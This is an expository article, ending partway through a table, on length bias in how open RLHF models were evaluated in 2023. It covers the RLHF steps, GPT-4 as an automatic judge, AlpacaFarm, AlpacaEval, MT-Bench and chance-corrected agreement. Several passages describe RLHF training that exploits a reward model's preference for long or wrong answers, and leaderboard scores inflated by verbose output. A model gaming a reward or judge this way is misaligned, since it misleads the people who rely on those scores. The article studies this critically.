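# Length Bias in the Evaluation of Open RLHF Models

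## How RLHF works and how chatbot answers are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and during 2023 university groups, non-profits and smaller companies tried to do the same with models they could publish. They mostly judged the results by having a stronger language model, usually GPT-4, compare answers.

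Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, started from LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta, and trained it on 10,000 example answers. They then applied RLHF, and the average answer grew from 278 characters to about 638. To measure improvement, they had a panel of OpenAI models, including GPT-4, compare the model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The panel chose the small model's answer on 36.7% of prompts before RLHF and 46.8% after.

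The ten-point gain is respectable, but it is hard to tell what improved. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the model before RLHF named work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. After RLHF, it gave a numbered list with a line or two explaining each cause. Some readers would find the list more useful, but others would see only extra length. When asked who made Berlin, the model before RLHF answered only that the German people did. One of the RLHF models wrote a long history claiming that tribes called Tubal and Jabal settled the site, that the Romans conquered it and renamed it "Berlinium", and that the modern city is the third largest in Germany. Berlin is the largest, and the Romans never held it. Dubois and colleagues asked whether the gains came from better factuality and reasoning or from style, and wrote that they could not tell whether their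 models had become more faithful or more knowledgeable.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found the same pattern with a different setup. They applied RLHF using question-answering data that OpenAI had collected for WebGPT, a system that answers questions using a web browser. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and a similar panel of judges preferred the new model to the old one 58% of the time.

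### The steps of RLHF

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, most of it from the web. This makes it good at continuing text but rather bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then kept generating text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

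Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model goes through the same next-token training on those answers until it replies in a similar manner. RLHF starts from the resulting SFT model, and researchers measure its gains against that model. Most open groups had in mind the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors. The paper's model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT.

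The next step is to collect preference data. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a person marks which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, since a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. They covered 33,000 prompts. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. The labels also don't record why a person preferred an answer.

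The third step turns these choices into a number. A reward model, itself a language model with its output layer replaced, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

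The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which in practice means pushing the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of labelers in the training set only 72% of the time, and those of labelers whose choices were not used in training 70% of the time. Any feature of an answer that helps predict people's choices will raise the score, and length is about the easiest feature to detect.

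In the reinforcement learning stage, a copy of the SFT model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the copy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts. No person reads the answers during this stage. The reward model's scores replace the labelers' judgments, so PPO also trains the model to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

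For that reason the objective contains a brake, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. PPO does not maximise the reward r alone but

r − β · log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, q is the probability that the SFT model assigns to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the brake. An answer that the new model produces a hundred times as readily as the SFT model did costs it 4.6 times β. OpenAI researchers were already using this combination of reward model, PPO and penalty on language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer,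 and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores mean something.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Dubois and colleagues chose 0.02 when they trained on human preferences and 0.002 when they trained on simulated ones. They also found that raising the reward improved their models' answers according to human raters up to a point, after which the raters liked the answers less even as the reward kept rising. The penalty discourages longer answers to some extent, because an SFT model that usually stops after two sentences gives a ten-sentence answer a low probability. But training will still favor long answers if the reward model scores them highly enough to outweigh the penalty.

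*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same objective but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping it close to the SFT model.

### Comparing answers that have no answer key

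A program can score a model on mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions by counting its correct answers, but most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% of the prompts OpenAI's customers were sending were for open-ended writing and 11.2% were for brainstorming, while classification and question answering together made up about 18%. One of their illustrative prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, which has many good replies and no list of them to check against.

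People find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to grade one reply alone, so the usual method is pairwise comparison. Researchers give two models the same prompt, show a rater both answers, and record which one the rater prefers. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the rater prefers its answer to a fixed opponent's, so 50% means the two are tied. Using more prompts makes the win rate more precise. With the 805 prompts that Dubois and colleagues used, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so their ten-point rise was too large to be explained by sampling error.

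A win rate also depends on the opponent. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. Once GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%.

When comparing many models, researchers often report Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model gets one score, calculated from all the wins and losses, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A's expected win rate against B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so A should win about 64% of the time with a 100-point lead. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with one point of reward difference corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

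Human raters are slow and expensive, so a language model can compare the answers instead. This automatic judge receives the prompt, the two answers and instructions, and outputs a verdict, which is called its "preference". Dubois and colleagues put the cost at $12 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for crowdworkers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) adds that the method scales and that the judge can write an explanation. By the end of 2023, open groups normally used automatic judges, on leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, to show that a new model was good.

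Many judges favour whichever answer they see first, and experimenters can partly cancel this bias by shuffling the order. Shuffling does not reduce length bias, because an answer is equally long in either position.

In *AlpacaFarm* the judge was a panel of thirteen prompts, five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. One of the GPT-4 prompts included an explicit instruction to favour long answers, and another to favour short ones. The same panel, with some random noise added, also supplied the preference data for the model in the opening example. If the panel favoured long answers, that bias would have shaped the model in training and then helped it in the evaluation.

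### Useful length and length bias

A longer answer can be better because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, gives the reason behind a recommendation, or includes a step without which the instructions fail. Stiennon and colleagues encountered this with summaries, where length confounds judgments of quality. Longer summaries cover more but take longer to read, so which length is better depends on how much the reader values coverage over speed. Singhal and colleagues, who are otherwise severe critics of RLHF and later trained models on a reward for length alone, accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise when it brings more information.

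A longer answer can also win because it looks thorough. Lambert points out that long answers can feel more complete, helpful or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly, as paid raters generally do. The Berlin answer looks well informed, and a rater who didn't check the tribes might well have chosen it.

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when its content does not justify that preference. Preferring an answer because it is more complete is not length bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls length bias in automatic judges "verbosity bias". These judges favour a longer response even when it is less clear or less accurate than a short one.

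A judge model can correctly prefer a complete answer to a cut-off one and still favor padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five recent models compare pairs of answers that differed in length. When the short answer was a cut-off copy of the long one, all five picked the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. When the long answer was longer because of padding, three of the five still tended to prefer it, one slightly preferred the short answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

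Counting how often the longer answer wins does not measure length bias. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the automatic panel chose it 64% of the time. Dubois and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the panel had picked up human preferences. But the figures would also fit if longer answers were usually better, or if people and models were both swayed by length. Separating these two explanations requires holding either content or length fixed while the other varies, and an ordinary win rate holds neither fixed.

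### What the open groups set out to reproduce

The frontier labs of 2023, the companies training the most capable models, were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The open groups were academic, non-profit and company teams that published their models and methods, including Stanford with Alpaca, Hugging Face with Zephyr, and the Allen Institute for AI with Tülu 2. The two groups had different budgets. Lambert puts the data budget that RLHF seemed to require at $100,000 to $1 million, whereas Dubois and colleagues spent about $3,000 on their human preference labels.

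The labs published little about their training, and it was not obvious that the reinforcement learning mattered. OpenAI had disclosed that Davinci003 was the only one of its "instruct" models to use PPO, but its predecessor, Davinci002, already worked very well. Many people thought supervised fine-tuning was enough.

Reproducing RLHF meant getting the steps after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to work in public and showing that they improved the model. It did not require matching ChatGPT, which no 7-billion-parameter model was going to do. The standard was InstructGPT, whose answers OpenAI's labelers preferred to the SFT model's 73% of the time. To claim similar success, an open group needed an RLHF model that beat its own SFT model in pairwise comparisons, usually judged by GPT-4 instead of the human labelers OpenAI had used.

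## What open groups measured in 2023

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers from five universities, working as LMSYS, released a chatbot called Vicuna and used GPT-4 to grade it. They put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of their announcement, *Vicuna* (2023).

Vicuna was an SFT model, trained without reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing site, and spent around $300 on computing. But groups doing RLHF soon adopted Vicuna's test questions and its kind of judge.

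The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and estimation puzzles. For each question, they put two chatbots' answers into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to rate both out of ten, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. ChatGPT's ratings totaled 693 out of a possible 800 and Vicuna's 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total. In the comparison with Google's Bard, Bard's total was 664 and Vicuna's 655.5, or nearly 99% of Bard's.

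A ratio of such totals is hard to interpret. Vicuna's own total ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which chatbot's answers GPT-4 compared it with. Alpaca 13B got 583 points to Vicuna's 704, or 83% of Vicuna's quality by the same arithmetic, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Plain LLaMA, with no instruction training, comes out at 74%. GPT-4 gave even LLaMA an average of more than six out of ten, and such generous scoring makes all the models look similar. Win counts are easier to interpret. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so ChatGPT won on the other 55%.

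The asterisk led to a note in which LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team added that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, which some of the questions tested. They did not mention length, and the announcement gave no answer lengths, although the instructions favoured fuller answers by making detail one of the four criteria. MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, one of the five universities, repeated the number in its own release, *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, as "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT", and treated it as evidence against the belief that bigger models give better answers.

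### AlpacaFarm's check against people

In May 2023 Dubois and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human raters, which LMSYS had not done. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave 34 applicants a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Later they dropped a worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This is slightly awkward in a study of whether GPT-4 matches people, though that worker may have been clicking at random. In their discussion of limitations, they report that the validation relied on 13 workers. Workers earned 25 cents per comparison, which the team expected to take no more than a minute, leaving little time to look anything up.

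The panel of thirteen prompts agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. A single crowdworker whose vote was not counted in that majority did about as well, agreeing with it on 66%.

Real workers contradict each other and themselves, so Dubois and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the panel's verdicts when producing training labels. This is equivalent to replacing half the verdicts with coin tosses, so they had to pay for only half the labels, and the price fell to $6 per thousand.

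They then ran most of their training methods twice, once with the panel supplying the preference data and judging the results, and once with the crowdworkers doing both. The win rates below are against Davinci003, with standard errors of at most 1.8 points.

| Model | Panel's labels, panel as judge (%) | Workers' labels, workers as judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
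| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4, asked for short answers | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT, asked for short answers | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

In best-of-1024, the SFT model writes 1,024 answers to a prompt, and the one that the reward model scores highest is returned. Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers picked this way, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair. The two columns rank the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical ranking. The correlation falls to 0.94 when the models that the team did not train are left out.

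In the workers' judgments, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, raising LLaMA from 6.5% to 44.3%, and PPO added another eleven points. The gain from PPO is good evidence that an open group could get RLHF to work, because people supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. But the PPO models trained on the workers' labels wrote answers averaging 496 to 683 characters, depending on how long training ran, compared with 278 for the SFT model. The workers also tended to prefer longer answers. When only one of the two answers had a list, the workers chose that answer 69% of the time, and the panel chose it 63% of the time.

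A PPO model trained on the panel's labels differs from one trained on the workers' labels, so the table doesn't show whether people like the models that the panel likes. Dubois and colleagues tested that too, and I think the result is the most important number in the paper for this subject.

When the workers judged the models, the best PPO model trained on the panel's labels won 43% of comparisons, while the SFT model won 44%. The same training method had gained ten points when the panel was the judge. A PPO model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, with no noise added, won 50% of the workers' comparisons.

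The result is also evidence that crowdworkers do not reward every long answer. Models trained on the panel's labels wrote long answers, averaging 638 characters after 20 steps of PPO and 863 after 80. LLaMA without fine-tuning wrote the longest answers of any model the team measured, averaging 951 characters, and lost nearly every comparison.

Length does seem to have affected one odd result. The workers gave a 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues did not believe the small model was better. They had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters so that its answers would fit the judges' prompts. Its answers averaged 333 characters, and both kinds of rater preferred longer ones. In a later evaluation without the limit, ChatGPT's win rate against Davinci003 was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%. The judge had also changed slightly,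 so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

The team counted the workers' and simulator's shared preference for length and lists in the simulator's favour, but also named the workers' apparent bias towards longer answers as one of the study's limitations.

### AlpacaEval

The same group turned the evaluation half of AlpacaFarm into a public benchmark, AlpacaEval, and documented it on the *AlpacaEval* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software. It kept AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, which came from five existing test sets, including Vicuna's 80 questions. Typical topics are the causes of the Great Depression and how to improve one's handwriting. A single GPT-4 prompt replaced the panel. GPT-4 receives the instruction and two answers in random order, then ranks the answers.

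The leaderboard first compared models against Davinci003. On an early version, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, ChatGPT 86.1%, Vicuna 13B 70.4% and AlpacaFarm's PPO model 41.2%. The PPO model's win rate rose to 46.5% with Claude as the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge it rose to 60.2%, which would put the model above Davinci003.

On 3 January 2024, AlpacaEval's developers replaced Davinci003 as the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, which also became the judge. They wanted a harder test that better reflected the state of the art, according to a later edition of PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Alpaca 7B won 26.5% against Davinci003 and 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate became the default on 12 March 2024. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the public leaderboard last changed on 27 December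 2024.

### Why AlpacaEval did not control for length

The developers knew about the problem from the start. They measured how often each candidate judge picked the longer answer when the two differed by more than 30 characters. The crowdworkers did so 64% of the time, the default GPT-4 judge 68%, and Vicuna's judge 74%. The developers reworded the default judge's prompt to lower its rate, advised users to avoid judges with rates above 70%, and printed a warning with the leaderboard. They randomized the order of the answers but did not correct the win rates for length.

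Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, gave as the reason that people showed similar biases in the data the team had analysed. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to predict what people will choose, because if raters lean towards longer answers, a judge without that leaning will predict their choices less well. The developers' main table of judges partly fits this, since the GPT-4 setup that agreed most often with the workers' majority (71%) also picked the longer answer most often (75%).

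A rule that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content, agreed with the workers' majority 62.2% of the time. A single worker agreed with it 65.7% of the time, the default GPT-4 judge 69.2%, and Vicuna's judge 63.2% (65.3% in the later edition). Random choice would agree about 50% of the time, so length alone could produce much of the agreement that seemed to validate automatic judges.

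The developers also ranked nine models with each judge and compared the rankings with the one from the crowdworkers' votes. The default judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the workers', compared with 0.27 for the ranking from always picking the longer answer. The large difference suggests that GPT-4's judgments reflected more than length, though the developers warn that nine models is a small sample.

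The bigger problem with the argument is that it holds only while nobody is trying to score well. In the AlpacaFarm data, length was a rough sign of a better answer, so a judge could favour longer answers without going far wrong. But if a team trains five versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on AlpacaEval, a judge that favours length will tend to pick one of the wordier versions, whether or not its answers are better. If many teams do this over a year, even unintentionally, length stops being a sign of quality among the models the leaderboard is supposed to rank. Dubois and colleagues came to this view in 2024, writing that builders could game the uncontrolled biases in ways that human biases would probably not allow.

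The human data also covered a narrow range of answer lengths. AlpacaFarm's models could write at most 300 tokens, and AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000. By March 2024, some open models on the leaderboard wrote answers averaging more than 2,500 characters, about four times the length of the PPO answers the crowdworkers had seen. People's preference for 600 characters over 300 is weak evidence about whether they prefer 2,500 to 1,200.

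A bias towards length is still a bias when people share it. The developers noticed that their workers favoured style over factual accuracy, and they suspected that the workers' preference for length came more from how the labels were collected than from what people prefer in general. If so, GPT-4 and the workers agreed partly because both read the answers hurriedly.

### Why groups used GPT-4 anyway

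The simplest reason to use a GPT-4 judge instead of crowdworkers was money. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model with Davinci003 on all 805 instructions. The default GPT-4 judge did this for about $11 at the prices on the PyPI page, and it took around 20 minutes instead of roughly eight hours of crowdworkers' time. In slides from October 2023, Dubois and colleagues put the cost of human labels at $2,000 per thousand, nearly seven times the rate in their paper. By 2024 a full AlpacaEval run cost less than $10 and took under three minutes.

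These differences add up because a team has to evaluate far more often than it publishes. PPO in AlpacaFarm ran for 390 steps, but the models were at their best after 40 to 80 and then got worse. To find that peak, a team has to score many checkpoints for every setting it tries. Few university groups could pay people to do that, and fewer had a team of labelers like OpenAI's. Human labeling also requires writing guidelines, testing applicants and rejecting careless ones, and according to the slides, collecting the preferences takes days to weeks.

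The other attraction was AlpacaEval's shared leaderboard, which listed a group's score beside those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Groups that hired their own raters could not compare their results with anyone else's. Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard, and the community added more than a hundred. The maintainers had the resources to rerun only models in the top five, so submitters had produced most of the other results themselves.

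Validation studies made GPT-4 look like a credible judge of model outputs. AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the MT-Bench paper reported good agreement too. Zephyr and Tülu 2, the best-known RLHF models from open groups in autumn 2023, also came with scores from GPT-4 as judge.

### Scores reported without lengths

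*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, November 2023) shows the habit in practice. It again concerns supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, but the measurement is the same. The paper tested whether a small, carefully chosen set of examples could train a model as well as a large one. The small set was LIMA, 1,000 examples with answers that often run to several paragraphs. The large sets had more than 56,000 examples each, with answers that tended to be shorter than a paragraph.

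The models trained on the large sets did better on conventional benchmarks with fixed answers, but the order reversed when Jha and colleagues ran AlpacaEval's pipeline on 300 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 preferred the 30-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA to its counterpart trained on the full large set 60.7% of the time, and to one trained on 1,000 examples from that set 79.5% of the time. The team read some of the answers and found that those from the LIMA models tended to be longer and to use bullet points.

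They concluded that LIMA gave models a style that suits open-ended questions. In their discussion section, they say the result may instead be because GPT-4 "simply prefers more verbose answers", and that they had not analysed the average length of the preferred and rejected answers. They had chosen GPT-4 as judge because of its published agreement with human raters, citing AlpacaEval and AlpacaFarm.

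One of their results doesn't fit well with the explanation that GPT-4 favored longer answers. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA plus 5,000 examples from the large set to the LIMA-only model 65.1% of the time. If the extra examples made the answers shorter, as seems likely, then GPT-4 was rewarding something other than length. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the mixture won only 46.7% of the time. Counting the words in each answer would have taken little effort and largely settled the question.

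## Automatic judges checked against human raters

In May and June 2023, several teams compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on the same answers, and most found reasonable agreement. But a judge can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still favour long ones, and the usual agreement measures make this bias hard to see.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The most influential test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS researchers collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA 13B without instruction training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each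 order, and the researchers recorded a win only if it chose the same answer both times and a tie otherwise.

They defined agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen person and GPT-4 would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it with ties as a third possible verdict, and again using only the comparisons without a tie. These are the results for the first question in each conversation:

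| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 and people agree more than 80% of the time, is based on figures that exclude ties. Excluding them cut the comparisons from 1,343 to 859. The missing third are those that a person or GPT-4 judged a tie, and those where GPT-4's verdict depended on which answer came first.

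Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were. It was close to 100% when one model nearly always beat the other, and about 70% when they were evenly matched. MT-Bench includes many easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against plain LLaMA. An RLHF model is usually much closer to the SFT model it started from, so the 70% figure is probably a better guide to how well GPT-4 can judge a reproduction of RLHF.

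The researchers also compared three judges with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, their public voting site. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. But in the same paper's test of verbosity, Claude and GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred answers padded with repeated lists. A judge can therefore agree with human voters more than 80% of the time and still have a severe length bias.

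GPT-4 agreed with human labelers slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which reassured people about using it as a judge. When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught things they had missed, or its fluent explanations may have persuaded them.

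Later that month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added GPT-4-graded MT-Bench scores to the public leaderboard and described the method as "validated" in the paper. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, still gives the figure of roughly 80%.

### Correcting for chance

Two judges who toss coins will agree half the time, so some of the 85% is luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, removes that part:

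κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For MT-Bench with ties, there are three possible verdicts. If two judges picked among them at random and equally often, they would agree one time in three. GPT-4 and a person agreed 66% of the time, so

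κ = (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

That is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Without ties, chance agreement is 50%, and the same formula gives (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. For two people, the values are just under 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without. After the correction, GPT-4 still agrees with a human rater as well as a second person does, but both look much less reliable than they do from the raw percentages.

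Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa against human raters for 21 judge models from nine providers. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper concludes that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement.

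Chance explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, since correcting 85% for chance gives 0.70. The percentages in the 2026 study leave out ties, but the kappas evidently include them. With three verdicts, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that LMSYS found when it included ties. So about 15 points of the gap come from chance and about 22 from including ties.

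MT-Bench also barely separates strong judges from weak ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, had a kappa of 0.45 on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, had 0.51. On JudgeBench, which has 350 comparisons labeled for which answer is correct, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.31 and Gemini's was 0.84. GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A judge can therefore match people's preferences fairly well without being able to tell whether an answer is right. Such a judge has to rely on something else, possibly length and formatting, which are always visible.

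### Agreement between people as the standard

Validation studies usually test whether GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, which is a low bar when people disagree a lot. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports a test on 200 pairs of texts, where raters chose the text better suited to a stated outcome. Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters, was 0.17 between people and 0.22 between people and GPT-4. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was a "reasonable surrogate" for human annotators. It did match the level of agreement between people, but that level was very low.

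*QLoRA* (May 2023), which introduced a method for fine-tuning large models on cheap hardware, cautioned that GPT-4's ratings of chatbots had apparently not yet been shown to track human judgment. In its own test, crowdworkers and GPT-4 compared eight chatbots on Vicuna's 80 questions. Kappa was 0.42 among the crowdworkers and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers' majority. The two sets of Elo ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.55, well below the 0.98 in AlpacaFarm.

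The crowdworkers and GPT-4 disagreed most about Guanaco 7B, the smallest of the team's own models, which the crowdworkers ranked third of eight and GPT-4 ranked last. Its predicted win rate against ChatGPT was 63% based on the crowdworkers' ratings and 38% based on GPT-4's. GPT-4 also rated its own answers 172 Elo points higher than the crowdworkers did. It seems unlikely that a 7-billion-parameter model really was better than ChatGPT, so GPT-4 was not obviously the worse judge of Guanaco 7B. The researchers also disagreed with each other about many of the answers when they compared ChatGPT with their largest model by hand.

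Automatic judges agree better with human raters when the questions are more specific. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and graders marked whether an answer met each one. The kappa between GPT-4.1 and the experts was 0.61, compared with 0.59 between two experts. It is easier to judge whether an answer mentions a particular point than which of two answers is better, and the criteria leave less room for length to affect the verdict.

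### The Hugging Face and Scale AI study

*Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes a June 2023 comparison of human raters with GPT-4 by Hugging Face and Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels. The team collected answers to 327 prompts, 25 of them about coding, from four open models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. Human raters judged each pair of answers for helpfulness and truthfulness on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). GPT-4 used the same scale, with a prompt adapted from Vicuna's that asked it to consider the level of detail.

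The team converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings. It then repeated the GPT-4 tournament with answers written by trained people as a fifth entry.

| | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with human answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 |
| Koala 13B | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 |
| OpenAssistant 12B | 986 | 972 | 985 |
| Human-written answers | not rated | not rated | 940 |
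| Dolly 12B | 802 | 812 | 824 |

People and GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order, and their ratings for each model differ by at most 14 points. This is about as close as the data allow, since the uncertainty on each rating is around 80 points. But the ratings span more than 300 points, so the models are not hard to rank. The agreement was also sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4 gave the rating 1 too often, and adding a sentence that asked it to correct for this bias moved Vicuna from first place to third.

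The human-written answers ranked below those of three of the four models. With a 208-point lead, Vicuna should beat them about 77% of the time. Hugging Face called the result confusing and suggested that GPT-4 favours the style of models trained on the output of other language models. Length probably contributed, since half of the human answers had 42 tokens or fewer. Scale's raters never compared the human answers with the models', so the study doesn't show which people would have preferred.

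Hugging Face published a few of GPT-4's verdicts, including one on a prompt asking for the genre of Gabriel García Márquez's novel *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The human answer was "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph calling the book a romance with elements of magical realism and historical fiction. It also mistook Fermina Daza, the woman in the story, for one of two men in love with "her". GPT-4 gave Koala the strongest possible preference and described its answer as "more detailed and accurate".

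Preferring Koala's answer is defensible, because "Fiction" is a low-effort reply and the genres Koala listed are useful. But GPT-4 was wrong to call the longer answer more accurate. The plot summary that made it longer was inaccurate, and GPT-4 did not mention the error.

Another prompt asked whether a document was relevant to a search query. The human answer was "relevant", which is correct and complete. Dolly wrote several paragraphs about the advantages and disadvantages of the answer, including how many characters it took up. GPT-4 rated Dolly's reply slightly better, though nothing in the reply's content clearly justifies that rating.

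The correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for commonsense reasoning, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summarization and 0.33 for code. Agreement was lowest on tasks where an answer can be plainly wrong, which Hugging Face took to mean that people are better than GPT-4 at noticing inaccuracies. It also reported that its GPT-4 evaluation was heavily biased against concise, correct answers.

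### Unique tokens and win rates in Tülu

The clearest early evidence on length came from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The team fine-tuned LLaMA models on a dozen public datasets and on mixtures of them, and named the models trained on their best mixture Tülu. They used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because open resources for reinforcement learning were still rare, so the study provides evidence about the judge but can't measure gains from RLHF.

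The team scored every model on AlpacaEval and on tests with fixed answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives results for LLaMA 13B trained on eight of the datasets. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 42.3% on MMLU.

| Training data | Average training answer (tokens) | MMLU (%) | Win rate against Davinci003 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
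| SuperNI | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| CoT | 53 | 44.2 | 6.0 |
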